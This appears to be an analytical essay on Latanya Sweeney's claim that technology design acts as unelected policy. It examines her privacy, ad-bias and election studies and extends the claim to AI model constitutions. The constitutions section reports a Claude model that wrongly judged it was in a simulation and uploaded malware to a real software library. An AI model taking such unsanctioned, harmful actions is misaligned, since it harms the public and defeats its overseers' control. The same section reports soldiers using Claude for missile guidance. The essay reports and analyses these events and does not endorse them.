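# Latanya Sweeney's argument that technology design is the new policymaker

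## What does Sweeney mean by calling technology design a policymaker?

Latanya Sweeney is an American computer scientist and a professor of government and technology at Harvard University. She became known for matching supposedly anonymous health records to named people, and later for finding racial bias in online advertising. She was chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, from January to September 2014, according to the agency. Since leaving, she has argued that the people who design technology set rules the public must live by, though nobody elected them. "Technology design" here means the choices that determine what a product does, allows, records and prevents, including its default settings and the business practice built into it.

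### The wording and its history

Sweeney called technology designers "the new policymakers" in *How technology designers will dictate our civic future*, an October 2015 session for science writers at MIT and the earliest dated version of the argument. She wrote in the abstract that their decisions "dictate the code by which we conduct our daily lives", that threats to privacy were the first wave, and that in time every law "comes up for grabs". She has reused that abstract, with small changes, for a decade. It appears in the University of Ottawa's *How technology impacts humans and dictates our civic future* (2017), the notice for a February talk, and in the programme of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. For the conference, Sweeney (2017) put AI in the title, *How AI Designers will Dictate Our Civic Future*, but barely changed the text about gadgets and online innovations.

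In February 2018 Sweeney gave a keynote at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, a meeting of computer scientists and lawyers in New York. She said that the design of a technology "is really the new policy", according to Quartz's *A Harvard professor thinks that tech's true power comes from design*. Hunter (2022), in *NSF CISE Distinguished Lecture*, reproduced her standard abstract, which by then began with "data-driven algorithms and technology designers". The thesis became a title in November 2024. Sweeney's *Talks & Media* lists a keynote that month for the National League of Women Voters called "Technology Design is the New Policymaker". This may be the online talk of 20 November that the League's Maine branch advertised under her older title, "How Technology Will Dictate Our Civic Future". She used the older title again for a lecture at Dartmouth College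 in January 2026.

Sweeney has at different times described the policymaker as a person, a design and an algorithm. The difference matters a little, because voters can elect or dismiss a person but not a design, which is made by a person and works more like a statute than a legislator. The most sensible reading is that designers are the policymakers and their designs are the policy.

In both 2017 abstracts, "every demographic value" is up for grabs, while elsewhere Sweeney has "every democratic value". The Tech Policy Lab's *Fall Distinguished Lecture with Prof. Latanya Sweeney* (2015) already has "democratic", and the abstract for the 2026 Dartmouth lecture, in the Neukom Institute's *Donoho Colloquium*, still has "demographic", so the difference is not a later correction. "Democratic" fits the argument, and "demographic" is probably a slip that survived as the text was copied. In a podcast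 interview with Harvard Kennedy School (2021), Sweeney said "democratic" and named privacy, fairness and elections as the values that technology had already put in question.

Sweeney calls the result technocracy. The word traditionally means government by technical experts. Her Harvard course description, quoted to her in a 2021 interview, uses it to mean a society in which technology design dictates the rules that govern daily life. People in this kind of technocracy can set rules without wanting to govern. For example, an engineer trying to get a sleep tracker into shops by spring may settle a question about medical privacy without realizing it.

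### The argument in five steps

Sweeney makes the case mostly in talks and interviews, through stories. The numbered version below is a reconstruction from them, not her own layout.

1. Through design, companies fix what people can do with a product and what the product records about them.
2. When a design succeeds in the market, other companies copy it unchanged.
3. Technology changes in months and policy changes in years.
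4. Designers are unelected, and they give social effects little thought.
5. So people live under rules that came from design and that no democratic body decided on.

The first premise is nearly self-evident. A product that cannot do something prevents it more reliably than a prohibition would. But a constraint in one product is hardly a rule for society if people can buy a different product, so the argument depends heavily on the second premise. When other companies copy the constraint, buyers can no longer avoid it by switching products. "Once a design or business practice works, it gets replicated just as it is," Sweeney said in the 2018 keynote. Her usual example is the first mass-market camcorder, which had no mute button; she told the Ford Foundation that smartphones still lack one when they record video.

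"Copied unchanged" is too strong as a general law of markets, though, because companies also compete by being different. Sweeney herself observed in 2021 that Apple was trying to sell itself as the privacy company. The premise is easier to defend for features that few buyers think about when they choose a product, such as a missing mute button or where sensor data is sent.

A Harvard Kennedy School profile quotes Sweeney saying that policy "moves in a function of years" and technology "in a function of months". At Dartmouth she treated speed of adoption as what separates the present industrial revolution from earlier ones. *Latanya Sweeney on the Technocracy*, in The Dartmouth Review, reports her point that developers can now send a design change to billions of people at once. This seems to conflict with the second premise, that designs can persist for forty years, but both can hold if new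 products arrive quickly while settled features pass from one product to the next. The two premises then reinforce each other, because by the time legislators look at a feature, it is everywhere and expensive to change. Sweeney told the Ford Foundation that a mute button is easy to add at the design stage and hard to add once a company has shipped millions of units. The argument is less clear for software, since a company that can push a bad default to a billion phones overnight can push the repair just as fast.

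Sweeney is fairly forgiving about why technologists give little thought to the social consequences of their designs. She says a team working on something like voice recognition already has a very hard problem and is reluctant to add society's constraints to it. The team then has to work out how to make money. In the 2021 interview she added that universities do not train technologists to look for social consequences, and that the rush to market leaves them no time to do so.

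In *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018*, written about the 2018 conference, the information scientist Sebastian Benthall (2018) argues that this way of talking attributes too much influence to engineers. Large technology companies also consist of product managers, salespeople, executives and shareholders, and they respond mainly to profit, government regulation and consumer behaviour. Benthall thinks computer science has little to do with why they are powerful. I think we should concede most of this. If "design" includes the business practice built into a product, then the designer is the company, which nobody elected either. But if companies design with an eye to the law, as Benthall's mention of regulation suggests, then democratic decisions already shape design. Step 5 therefore needs a qualification, because legislators required or knowingly allowed some of what design imposes.

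Sweeney's complaint is also better stated as a lack of public authority and accountability than as a lack of elections. The staff of the FTC are unelected too, but Congress grants them authority, they must give reasons for their decisions, and courts can overrule them. None of this is true of a company choosing a default setting.

### A bed and a watch

Sweeney's clearest example in the 2018 keynote compared two ordinary products. New Sleep Number beds had sensors that monitored sleep, and the Apple Watch monitored physical activity. Both took readings from the owner's body to support the owner's health. According to Quartz, the bed sent its readings to the company's servers, while the watch kept them on the device or a connected iPhone unless the owner shared them.

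The bed's user agreement then dealt with ownership. The buyer assigned to the company "complete and sole ownership in and to the Data", and did so on behalf of "any Child or other person" who used the service through the bed. The company could sell the record of a person's nights, share it or analyse it. A spouse who had never seen the agreement was, on its terms, a party to it. (Whether a court would have upheld that is another matter.)

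A legislature might well have debated who holds the data that a household device collects from a body. In these cases, the manufacturer held the data from the bed, while the wearer held the data from the watch. These are de facto rules, constraints that people live with although no legislature or regulator adopted them. The example illustrates the first premise. It also shows that the bed's function did not require the manufacturer to hold the sleep data, which could have stayed in the bedroom.

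The bed example fits the rest of the argument less well. Two successful companies had made opposite choices, so copying had not yet made one design the standard. The bed's rule was also only half technical. Sending data to a server gives a company possession of it, but the claim to ownership rested on a contract, which has force only because courts enforce contracts. Without the contract, the company would still have the data but a much weaker claim to it. The rule came from both engineering and private law, where US legislators had not set one.

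### What Winner and Lessig had already said

The idea that designed objects can govern people as laws do is much older than 2015. Its most famous example comes from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Robert Moses, the planner who shaped much of twentieth-century New York, had built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses. Winner wrote that this kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, away from the beach at the far end. The overpasses had the effect of a discriminatory bylaw and remained after Moses had gone. Winner also pointed to unintended exclusion, such as buildings that shut out disabled people through simple neglect. Sweeney makes a similar point about designers who never considered such effects.

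The phrase "code is law", associated with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, is even closer to Sweeney's claim. Lessig (2000) wrote in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* that each age has its own threat to liberty, and that the regulator of the new age is code, the software and hardware that make cyberspace what it is. The internet's basic protocols move data without checking who sent it or what it contains. This made speech hard to censor and crime hard to trace, although no parliament had decided on either outcome. When Lessig wrote, commerce was already changing this code.

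Lessig made a comparison similar to that of the bed and the watch. A website that admits only adults could check age with either of two kinds of digital certificate. One would let visitors prove their age and reveal nothing else. The other would also disclose their name, address and citizenship, because its makers had given users no way to show less. Both would verify age, but only the first would protect privacy. Which one people get depends on the choices of coders, and those depend on the incentives that the market and the law give them. Lessig concluded that the public can choose only whether to have a collective role in those decisions or to let coders select its values. His conclusion is close to Sweeney's point that no one elected the people who design technology.

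Winner and Lessig made the core argument before Sweeney. She mainly adds an account of how a private choice becomes a public rule. Lessig was writing about the architecture of a single shared network, where one change to the code automatically reaches everyone. A design decision in a consumer product such as a bed has to spread before it can govern society, and Sweeney attributes that spread to copying and the lag in policy. Her examples also extend beyond cyberspace to bedrooms, shops and school buses. Winner and Lessig argued from history and hypothetical architectures, while Sweeney runs experiments, cheap enough for undergraduates to repeat, that show a particular product conflicting with a particular law or value. She calls such a conflict a technology-society clash.

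### Is it technological determinism?

Titles such as "How Technology Will Dictate Our Civic Future" invite the old charge of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives society along with it. Winner rejected the naive form of this view and said that people who fail to see how social and economic forces shape technologies "have not gotten very far". He still faced the charge. In a 1999 article, "Do Politics Have Artefacts?", the sociologist Bernward Joerges argued that the story of the bridges was historically wrong, because the authorities already barred buses from the parkways and there were other roads to the beach. If he is right, a traffic rule kept the buses out, and the height of the overpasses made little difference.

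A bad example does not refute Winner's general point, but Joerges's criticism suggests checking Sweeney's cases for a statute, contract or commercial decision behind the design before attributing a social effect to the design itself. In the case of the Sleep Number bed, there is a user agreement behind the design.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies and a colleague of Sweeney's at the Kennedy School, has argued more broadly against technological determinism. *The Dangerous Appeal of Tech* (Jasanoff, 2021) gives the example of the Industrial Revolution's effect on Bengal's textile industry. The new machines arrived along with British rule and British tariffs, which did much to determine whose cloth could be sold where. A determinist would attribute the ruin of Bengal's weavers to the machines alone. Jasanoff also contrasts US subsidies for vaccine makers with decades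 of low investment in care for the elderly. Governments choose which technologies to fund, so policy comes before design as well as after it.

Sweeney's repeated proposals to change technology are a good answer to the charge that she thinks it runs by itself. At the FTC she worked on the tracking of shoppers. Phones searching for Wi-Fi broadcast a unique identifier so that they could join a known network without delay, and a shop that picked up the signal at three points could work out where a customer was standing and for how long. The agency was considering whether shoppers should have to opt in to tracking or opt out of it. Looking at how phones work turned up other options. The phone could keep changing its identifier, as Apple's phones now do, or it could have a button that cut the signal at once. Sweeney said in 2021 that social scientists who treat a device as a sealed box miss design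 changes that may be easier to make than policy. The example conflicts with technological determinism because the same technology supports several different rules and people choose among them.

The objection is partly right. "Technology has this incredible habit of replicating itself," Sweeney said in the 2018 keynote, but it is companies that copy what makes money, under laws that let them. Her phrasing hides the actors whom Benthall and Jasanoff want in view. The Wi-Fi story is awkward too, because Apple made the change and shoppers had no more say in the better rule than in the worse one.

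### A weak claim and a strong one

Much of the disagreement arises because Sweeney's phrase covers two claims. The weaker claim is that design has effects like those of policy. It determines what very large numbers of people can and can't do, and who gets what, and it serves as the rule where legislators haven't made one. The stronger claim is that design overrides policy, so when a successful product conflicts with a law, the product's design prevails.

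The examples of the bed and the watch are enough to establish the weak claim, which hardly anyone in this debate denies. Benthall and Joerges dispute what lies behind a design, but the design could still constrain people once it exists. The standard abstract comes closer to the strong claim, saying that every law is up for grabs and likely to "be redefined by what technology does or does not enable". Sweeney was more moderate in a 2021 conversation, where she said that policy could help and that people should fight for it, though she doubted it would arrive in time.

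The mismatch in speed is a reason to expect the law to come late, but a late law can still override a design, so the mismatch does not establish the strong claim. US legislators could have voided the bed's ownership clause at any time. Lessig had already suggested one way to do it, in discussing a case where music software was secretly reporting on its users. He proposed making personal data the property of the individual, so that taking it without permission would be theft. A case supports the strong claim only if a law was in force before the product arrived, and lawmakers then rewrote it to fit the product or the authorities stopped enforcing it. If the company had to redesign the product instead, the case counts against the claim. The camcorder case at least meets the first condition, because recording a conversation without consent was already illegal when the camcorder came onto the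 market.

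## Do Sweeney's own cases show design making the rules?

### The camcorder without a mute button

Sony's first camcorder recorded sound with every video and had no button to turn the sound off. Sweeney told the Ford Foundation that American law at the time let people photograph others in public but required consent to record a conversation. A woman in Pennsylvania strapped a camcorder to her child to record what happened on the school bus, and police arrested her for illegal wiretapping. Sweeney said Pennsylvania law now requires video recording on all the state's school buses, and she attributed the change to the missing button.

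Several details need correcting. The interview dates the camcorder to 1984, while The Dartmouth Review gives 1983, the year Sony's Betamovie went on sale. The consent rule was narrower than Sweeney suggests. Federal law and most states let people record conversations they take part in, so a father filming a birthday party usually broke no law. Pennsylvania is one of the minority of states that require everyone's consent. In 2014, legislators added an exception to the state's wiretapping statute that allows, but does not require, schools to record sound on buses for discipline or security if the school board has adopted a policy and posted a notice in each bus.

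Sweeney's evidence here is an anecdote. Neither account names the woman or dates the arrest, and the order of events does not establish that legislators changed the law because of the camcorder.

The case still comes closest to the strong claim, that design overrides law, because the wiretapping law came first and legislators later relaxed it. But they took about thirty years, attached conditions, and wrote the exception for schools, so it would not help a parent who hid a recorder on a child. In the meantime the old law remained in force and was used against a customer. Sony had made sound recording the default and left buyers to find out when it was a crime. Its design therefore set a de facto rule, but a more modest one than a rewritten statute.

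### Governor Weld's medical records

The evidence is better for the re-identification of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, because Sweeney did the matching herself. The Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees, gave researchers the employees' medical data. It had removed names, addresses and Social Security numbers but left in each patient's date of birth, sex and ZIP code. In effect, the commission had decided that medical histories could be shared once the names were removed.

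Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived. Some retellings have her buying the health data for $20, but the money bought the voter list, as Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, makes clear. It came on two diskettes and gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. The match, which Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, describes, went as follows:

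1. Six people on the list had Weld's date of birth.
2. Three of the six were men.
3. Only one of the three lived in Weld's ZIP code.
4. The same birth date, sex and ZIP code in the insurance data then led to his medical record.

Sweeney then used the 1990 census to estimate that the same three facts would single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle assumed that births fall evenly across the year. If *n* people of the same sex and birth year live in one ZIP code, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's birthday is then (364/365)^(*n*−1). That chance is about 62% with 174 people and about 6% with 1,000, as in a student district.

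Golle lacked the detail about Sweeney's method needed to explain the gap. Part of the gap may exist because 87% was an upper limit. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page where people can check their own uniqueness, gives the figure as "at most 87 percent". Also, a person whose combination of facts is unique will not necessarily be identified. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that in a later test on volunteers who had shared their DNA data, Sweeney put names to 241 of the 579 who had given all three facts, or 42%. The project that held the data confirmed 97% of those names, allowing for nicknames.

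The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones challenges the Weld match itself in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012). The voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's population, so an unregistered man in the same ZIP code could have shared Weld's birthday. About 150 to 175 men of Weld's age lived in that ZIP code, which gives the match a 62% to 66% chance of being right. The match became certain only because Weld had collapsed in public in May 1996 and reporters had covered the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis. Barth-Jones concludes that the voter list was neither necessary nor sufficient to identify Weld.

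This is a good objection to treating Weld as a typical patient. It is a much weaker defense of the commission's decision to release the data, because on Barth-Jones's account anyone who had followed the news could have picked out the governor's record without buying the $20 voter list.

The federal government responded by regulating. Congress had passed HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, in 1996, and the health department was still writing the privacy rule under it. In 2000 the department answered critics of its draft by saying "we remain convinced by the evidence found in the MIT study". Harvard Kennedy School says, less exactly, that HIPAA "was revised" as a result. The rule took effect in April 2003. Its "Safe Harbor" method lets a data holder release the year of birth but not the full date, and normally only the first three digits of the ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculates that under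 those limits Weld would have been one of about 7,300 men with matching details. In a government test in 2011, a team of experts with access to commercial data correctly identified two of about 15,000 patients.

So in this case the law overrode the design. The change took about six years, which fits Sweeney's point about the pace of policy, and it left gaps. States still decide how to remove identifying details from the hospital data they share, according to *Risks to Patient Privacy*, a later study that re-identified patients in Maine and Vermont. The designer was also a public body rather than a technology company.

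### Advertisements that suggested an arrest

Sweeney's best-known study of bias began with a search for her own name. The search brought up an ad suggesting that she had an arrest record, which she did not have. The ad was for Instant Checkmate, a company that sold public records, and Google's AdSense system had placed it.

In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether race made a difference. She assembled 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on names given mostly to Black or mostly to white babies, and collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names. She searched for each full name on google.com and reuters.com in September and October 2012. Photographs found with the names suggested that the first names predicted race well. The table gives the share of Instant Checkmate's ads whose wording suggested an arrest.

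| Site | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names | Chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| reuters.com | 291 of 488 (60%) | 308 of 638 (48%) | 14.32, p < 0.001 |
| google.com | 335 of 366 (92%) | 53 of 66 (80%) | 7.71, p < 0.01 |

The gap is about twelve percentage points on both sites. Sweeney's headline figure, that a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely to get such an ad, is the ratio of 60% to 48%. Arrest records did not explain the pattern. A search for Latanya Farrell produced an arrest ad, although the company had no arrest record under that name. Searches for three women named Jill produced neutral ads, even though the company had arrest records under all three names.

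The significance test probably overstates the certainty, because it treats every ad as an independent observation, and ads for the same first name tended to be similar. On Reuters, 86% of the ads for people called DeShawn mentioned arrest, but so did 81% for Dustin, a white-identifying name, and only 25% for Imani, a Black-identifying one. Latanya, at 42%, was below the average for white names. The study is in effect a comparison of about sixty first names, with a lot of variation within each group. It is somewhat reassuring that the difference was in the same direction on both sites.

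Sweeney could see which ads appeared but not why. An advertiser could give Google several texts for the same search. Google's system started by treating them as equally likely to attract a click, then showed more often whichever text people clicked. At least three explanations fit the results:

- Instant Checkmate may have supplied arrest texts more often for Black-identifying names. Its founders denied this and said that they had assigned texts by groups of last names.
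- People searching may have clicked the arrest text more often when the name sounded Black, and the system learned from them.
- Google's practice of storing ads for quick delivery may have favoured texts that it had already loaded.

Telling these apart would have required the advertiser's instructions and Google's click records. Sweeney wrote that the question was beyond the paper's scope.

She has since been much firmer about the law. "That's a violation of the Civil Rights Act," she told Harvard Kennedy School in 2021, without citing a provision or court ruling. Her paper does not support this. In it she wrote that Title VII, the part of the act that covers employment, does not apply unless the person has an arrest record and can prove that an employer used the ad or the company's information. She added that the advertiser might claim constitutional protection for commercial speech. Other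 parts of the act cover places such as hotels and restaurants, and programmes that receive federal money, but none plainly covers an ad beside a search result.

The paper's more cautious reading makes the case more useful to her argument. If the ads had clearly been illegal, the remedy would have been to enforce the law. But the law regulated the employer's decision, and an ad could influence that decision without leaving proof. The design operated where civil rights law did not reach, more than it overrode that law. The people affected had not chosen the product either, since it could affect them whenever somebody searched for their name.

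### Voter registration websites

The websites in the fourth case belonged to governments. In 2016, 35 states and Washington, DC, let voters change their registration details online. Sweeney, Yoo and Zang found in *Voter Identity Theft* that all 36 sites checked identity by asking for personal details that other people could obtain. In practice, the sites treated anyone who knew those details as the voter. An impostor could change a voter's address, and the voter would then go to the wrong polling place on election day.

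The researchers estimated that submitting false changes for 1% of voters across all 36 sites would cost between $10,081 and $24,926. In 2021 Sweeney gave a lower price, $9,000, and a larger effect, "a few percentage points". She also said provisional ballots, which officials set aside until they have checked eligibility, do not count in most states. But according to the study, 24 states reject provisional ballots cast in the wrong precinct, and officials counted 62% of all provisional ballots in full in 2016.

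There was some evidence of a real attack. Before California's Republican primary in June 2016, someone changed the party affiliation of voters in Riverside County, possibly hundreds, and some could not cast a valid Republican ballot. The state reportedly could not trace the culprit because it had kept too few records of visits to its site. The researchers recommended keeping such records as one protection, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Voter registration*.

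Election officials were calmer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) quoted Jonathan Marks, a Pennsylvania election official, who compared a registration to a bank account and said that he checked his own account online from time to time, though he was not a nervous person. Charles Stewart, an election expert at MIT, advised voters not to panic, to read any notice that came in the mail and to look up their own records. The researchers acknowledged that checks behind the scenes could have stopped some false changes, and their estimate covers only the cost of submitting changes, not of getting them accepted. Still, telling voters to keep checking leaves them to make up for a weakness in the site, much as Sony left camcorder buyers to work out the wiretapping law.

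Impersonating a voter was already illegal and remained so. The websites made the law easier to evade by making the offence cheap and hard to trace.

The case fits poorly with a complaint about unelected designers. States adopted online registration to save money (Arizona's cost per registration fell from 83 cents on paper to 3 cents online), and a presidential commission recommended it in 2014 while warning about security. The practice spread by copying, as Sweeney's argument predicts, but slowly and without a market. Arizona began in 2002, and 31 states had it by June 2016. Public authority did not prevent the weakness, and by Sweeney's account most of the affected states still had it in 2021. The decision to go online had public backing, but the choice of what would count as proof of identity probably looked like a technical detail. If so, the problem is treating such choices as technical,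 which governments can do as easily as companies.

### Harm without intent

In the 2021 interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Sweeney treated her privacy, advertising and election experiments as a sequence that now extends to every democratic value. The sequence follows the order in which she studied the problems, which may not be the order in which technology caused them. Her extrapolation from three values to all of them is a reasonable warning, since the three cases involve very different technologies, but three experiments cannot establish it.

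Sweeney's cases give better support to the claim that design can cause harm nobody intended. The insurance commission wanted to help researchers and thought it had protected patients. The states wanted cheaper and more accurate voter rolls. As far as anyone has shown, Sony just left out a button. In the advertising case, Instant Checkmate may have made a deliberate choice, but the pattern could have arisen without one. Even if the company supplied identical texts for every name and Google's engineers never thought about race, a small difference in what people clicked would have been enough to produce it, because the system was built to show more of whatever got clicks.

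Only the advertising system learned from its users, which makes its kind of harm harder to catch than the others. Before release, an inspector could have seen the missing button, the birth dates in the insurance file or the questions on a voter website. The bias in the ads could have developed afterwards, without anyone choosing it or writing code that mentioned race. Sweeney found it by comparing results for two groups of names.

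US employment law already has a test of this type, based on effects, not intent. A practice is suspect if one group's rate of favourable outcomes is less than 80% of another's. Sweeney applied the test to the share of ads with neutral wording. The share for Black-identifying names was 77% of the share for white-identifying names on Reuters and 40% on Google, so the ads would have failed the test on both sites if they had been hiring decisions.

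## What does the argument say about AI, and can law still set the rules?

### Sweeney's own statements about AI

Sweeney has spoken about AI since her 2017 conference talk, mostly in short remarks. Her course description, which Harvard Kennedy School quoted in 2021, listed fields that algorithms already influenced, including health care, housing, insurance, education, employment and banking. Her concern at that stage was software that sorts people, like the advertising system she had tested.

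After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Sweeney turned to AI that generates text. In October 2023 she moderated a Harvard panel on AI and elections. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy*, she called the moment a possible third industrial revolution and warned that campaigns could in theory tailor false information to each voter. When panelist Sharad Goel, a public policy professor, suggested that ChatGPT might be used to check facts in real time, Sweeney disagreed. She said that generative AI kept producing "vile" and "racist" statements and that what it presented as fact was "problematic". Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so that objection would need new evidence today, but the worry about tailored persuasion does not depend on chatbots being unreliable.

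The producers' summary of On Being's 2023 radio interview, *Latanya Sweeney — On Shaping Technology to Human Purpose*, says Sweeney finds generative AI equally exciting and alarming. It also says she insists that people don't have to accept the harms of digital technology to get its benefits.

Her most detailed recent writing on AI is about who gets to use it. In a May 2025 paper, *Trustworthy AI Data Communities (AI-DCs)*, Sweeney, Barker and Shank argued that AI is leaving smaller companies behind because they have too little data and too few skilled staff to train their own tools. About 74% of US manufacturing firms have fewer than 20 employees. Sweeney and her coauthors proposed that small firms pool their data under privacy safeguards. They didn't mention unelected policymakers, but their argument bears on her thesis because if only large companies have enough data to build AI tools,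 they alone will make the design choices.

*Time* magazine put Sweeney on its 2025 list of the hundred most influential people in AI. Responding in Harvard Gazette's *Latanya Sweeney on Time magazine’s list of 100 Most Influential People*, she spoke of putting "democracy, equity, and accountability at the center" of technology. At Dartmouth in January 2026, she worried more specifically that AI isolates people in an "echo chamber" of curated information, which harms politics. The Dartmouth Review mixes this with its reporter's own thoughts on recommendation algorithms, so it is hard to tell how far she developed the point.

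Sweeney appears to have taken no public position on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) or on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Nothing she has said about privacy or elections implies a position on either.

### A thousand machine-written comments

The most substantial experiment on AI from Sweeney's circle is now seven years old. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Max Weiss tested whether machine-written comments submitted to a US government consultation could be distinguished from human ones. Weiss was a Harvard undergraduate who had taken courses in technology science, the programme Sweeney teaches in, and she edits the journal that published his paper.

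US agencies must invite comments on proposed rules and consider the relevant ones. The consultation in question concerned Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Idaho wanted federal permission to attach work requirements to it. The experiment took place in October 2019 and went as follows:

1. Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments on similar proposals from 17 other states and replaced the names of states, cities and governors with Idaho's.
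2. He used them to adapt the smallest version of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI had made public that year. It produced 179,034 different comments.
3. He read 2,082 of these and kept the 1,001 that he found most coherent and relevant.
4. A program on an old laptop submitted them over four days. After 897 comments the website blocked the laptop's address, and the program sent the remaining 104 through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt.
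5. When the consultation closed, he told the agency what he had done and withdrew all of them.

The 1,001 comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 that the agency received. Weiss then recruited people online to judge a sample. The 108 who passed a screening test classified 20 comments each and were right 49.6% of the time, about the rate expected from chance. They recognized 67% of the human comments but only 31% of the machine-written ones, so they tended to answer "human" for both kinds rather than guess at random.

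Weiss had discarded about half of what he read, and the survey used only comments of fewer than 500 characters. The result therefore applies to short comments written by GPT-2 and screened by a person. That limitation was important in 2019 but hardly matters now, when ordinary chatbots write fluent comments with no editing. The finding about the website has lasted better. The site offered a text box and a submit button and required almost no proof that a person was using them. Weiss put the cost of the operation at under $100.

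The paper ends with a warning that echoes Sweeney, about actors "whom no one elected" who redefine the comment process through what technology lets them do. But those actors exploit a tool, while Sweeney's thesis is about the people who design one. OpenAI designed the text generator, and the government designed the form, as it had designed the voter registration websites. The legal duty to consider relevant comments stayed in force, but machine-written comments made it harder to carry out because there were so many of them and some were false testimony, including one that claimed 35 years of experience as a social worker in Idaho. The false testimony is arguably the worse problem, since a consultation is not a vote and an agency need not give an argument weight in proportion to how often it appears.

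Sweeney said in Harvard Gazette's *How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)* (2020) that several groups within the federal government were making changes because of the study. A later case suggests that local agencies still face the problem. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator voted 7–5 against surcharges that would have raised the price of gas water heaters and furnaces. More than 20,000 comments opposing the plan came through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns, according to public records that Government Technology describes.

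The evidence that AI defeated the rule is weak. The regulator contacted about 175 of the people named on the emails. Five replied, and three said they had sent nothing. Planning Magazine adds that the agency never definitively established that AI had written the comments. The board had another reason to vote no. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the US attorney in Los Angeles had warned that the federal government would challenge any such measure in court.

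### Model constitutions as private rules

Sweeney does not seem to have applied her thesis to the training of today's language models, so the application that follows extends her argument, and she may not agree with it.

A company that trains a chatbot has to decide what the chatbot will refuse to do, what it will disclose and what it will recommend. For example, the company must decide whether the chatbot should tell a worried parent the lethal dose of a common painkiller, or volunteer that a landlord's demand looks illegal. Some developers now write these decisions into a model constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave and why, and train the model to follow it. The decisions then act as de facto rules on what help users can get from the chatbot.

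Two such documents were the background to a September 2026 Harvard panel described in *One effort to safeguard humanity* (Larkin, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had published an 84-page constitution in January, and Microsoft had published a "humanist AI code of conduct" three days before the panel. Both companies tell their models not to deceive users or facilitate crimes, but they differ on whether an AI system could matter morally. Microsoft rejects the idea of AI welfare or legal personhood, while Anthropic says that it is "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status. A legislature might one day want to debate that question. For now each company has adopted its own answer, much as the makers of the bed and the watch did on who should hold data from a customer's body.

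Microsoft's text is a weaker example because, according to a September 2026 report in THE Journal, it was a draft that the company had not yet used in training.

Sweeney's first premise, that design fixes what people can do with a product, needs some adjustment for AI, because a trained model follows its constitution most of the time, whereas a camcorder without a mute button never mutes. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, conceded at the panel that Claude would not always follow its constitution. Larkin gives the example of Mythos 5, then the most advanced Claude model, which wrongly concluded that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. Someone caught the malware and took it down within an hour. In another case, Yemeni soldiers used Claude to help design missile-guidance software before Anthropic banned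 the accounts.

The rule people live under is therefore the model's actual behaviour, and the constitution is only the developer's attempt to produce it. So "designers are the policymakers" slightly overstates designers' control. Reading the constitution is also not enough to check the rule. Someone has to test the model, as Sweeney tested the advertising system by searching for names.

The premise about copying is harder to judge. The two documents overlap on deception and crime, but competition has not yet erased real differences between them. A user who dislikes one chatbot can open another, but banks, hospitals and employers build services on a few companies' models, and the patients and job applicants who deal with those services have no say in which model is used. This puts them in a similar position to the people whose names triggered arrest ads.

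Sweeney's claim that designers give little thought to social effects does not hold for Anthropic. The company wrote at length about its model's effects and consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge, a Vatican official and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who moderated the panel. Sweeney's examples combine two complaints, that designers are careless and that they lack authority. The AI case separates them, because a company can be careful and still lack authority. Consulting the reviewers does not give Anthropic that authority, because Anthropic chose them.

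The word "constitution" obscures this somewhat. Larkin quotes Thomas Jefferson's wish, from 1798, to bind men down "by the chains of the constitution". Jefferson meant the people who hold power, whereas Anthropic's document binds the model, and the company can rewrite the document. Zittrain noted at the panel that Anthropic has been open about the difference. Publishing the document does have some value, since outsiders can criticize rules they can read, and most product designs come with no such explanation.

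Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accepted the point about authority almost in Sweeney's words. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a November 2025 CBS interview in which Amodei said he was uneasy that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions. Asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He gave this as a reason for regulation.

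Amodei's admission would usually deserve extra weight if it went against his own interest, but whether it did is disputed. When Anthropic publicized a cyberattack by AI that same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening legislators so that they would regulate its open-source competitors out of existence. Meta also had an interest, since it had released open-source models. Whatever Amodei's motives, the fact he conceded is not in doubt. He has also said that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which supports Benthall's view that profit explains more about design than engineers' attitudes do.

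### Can legislators and courts still overrule a design?

In *Who Elected Big Tech?*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2025) makes an argument close to Sweeney's but centred on the law. She calls technology companies "digital sovereigns" that have something like governmental power without a government's constitutional duties. Part of the problem, on this view, is that the First Amendment stops the US government from censoring speakers but does not apply to a private algorithm that buries what they say. Yet Stanger traces the companies' freedom to Section 230, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Congress passed that provision in 1996 and could repeal it.

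The main objection to applying Sweeney's thesis to AI is that companies set the rules only where legislators let them, and legislators can take that power back. Three decisions from 2026 make it possible to test this objection.

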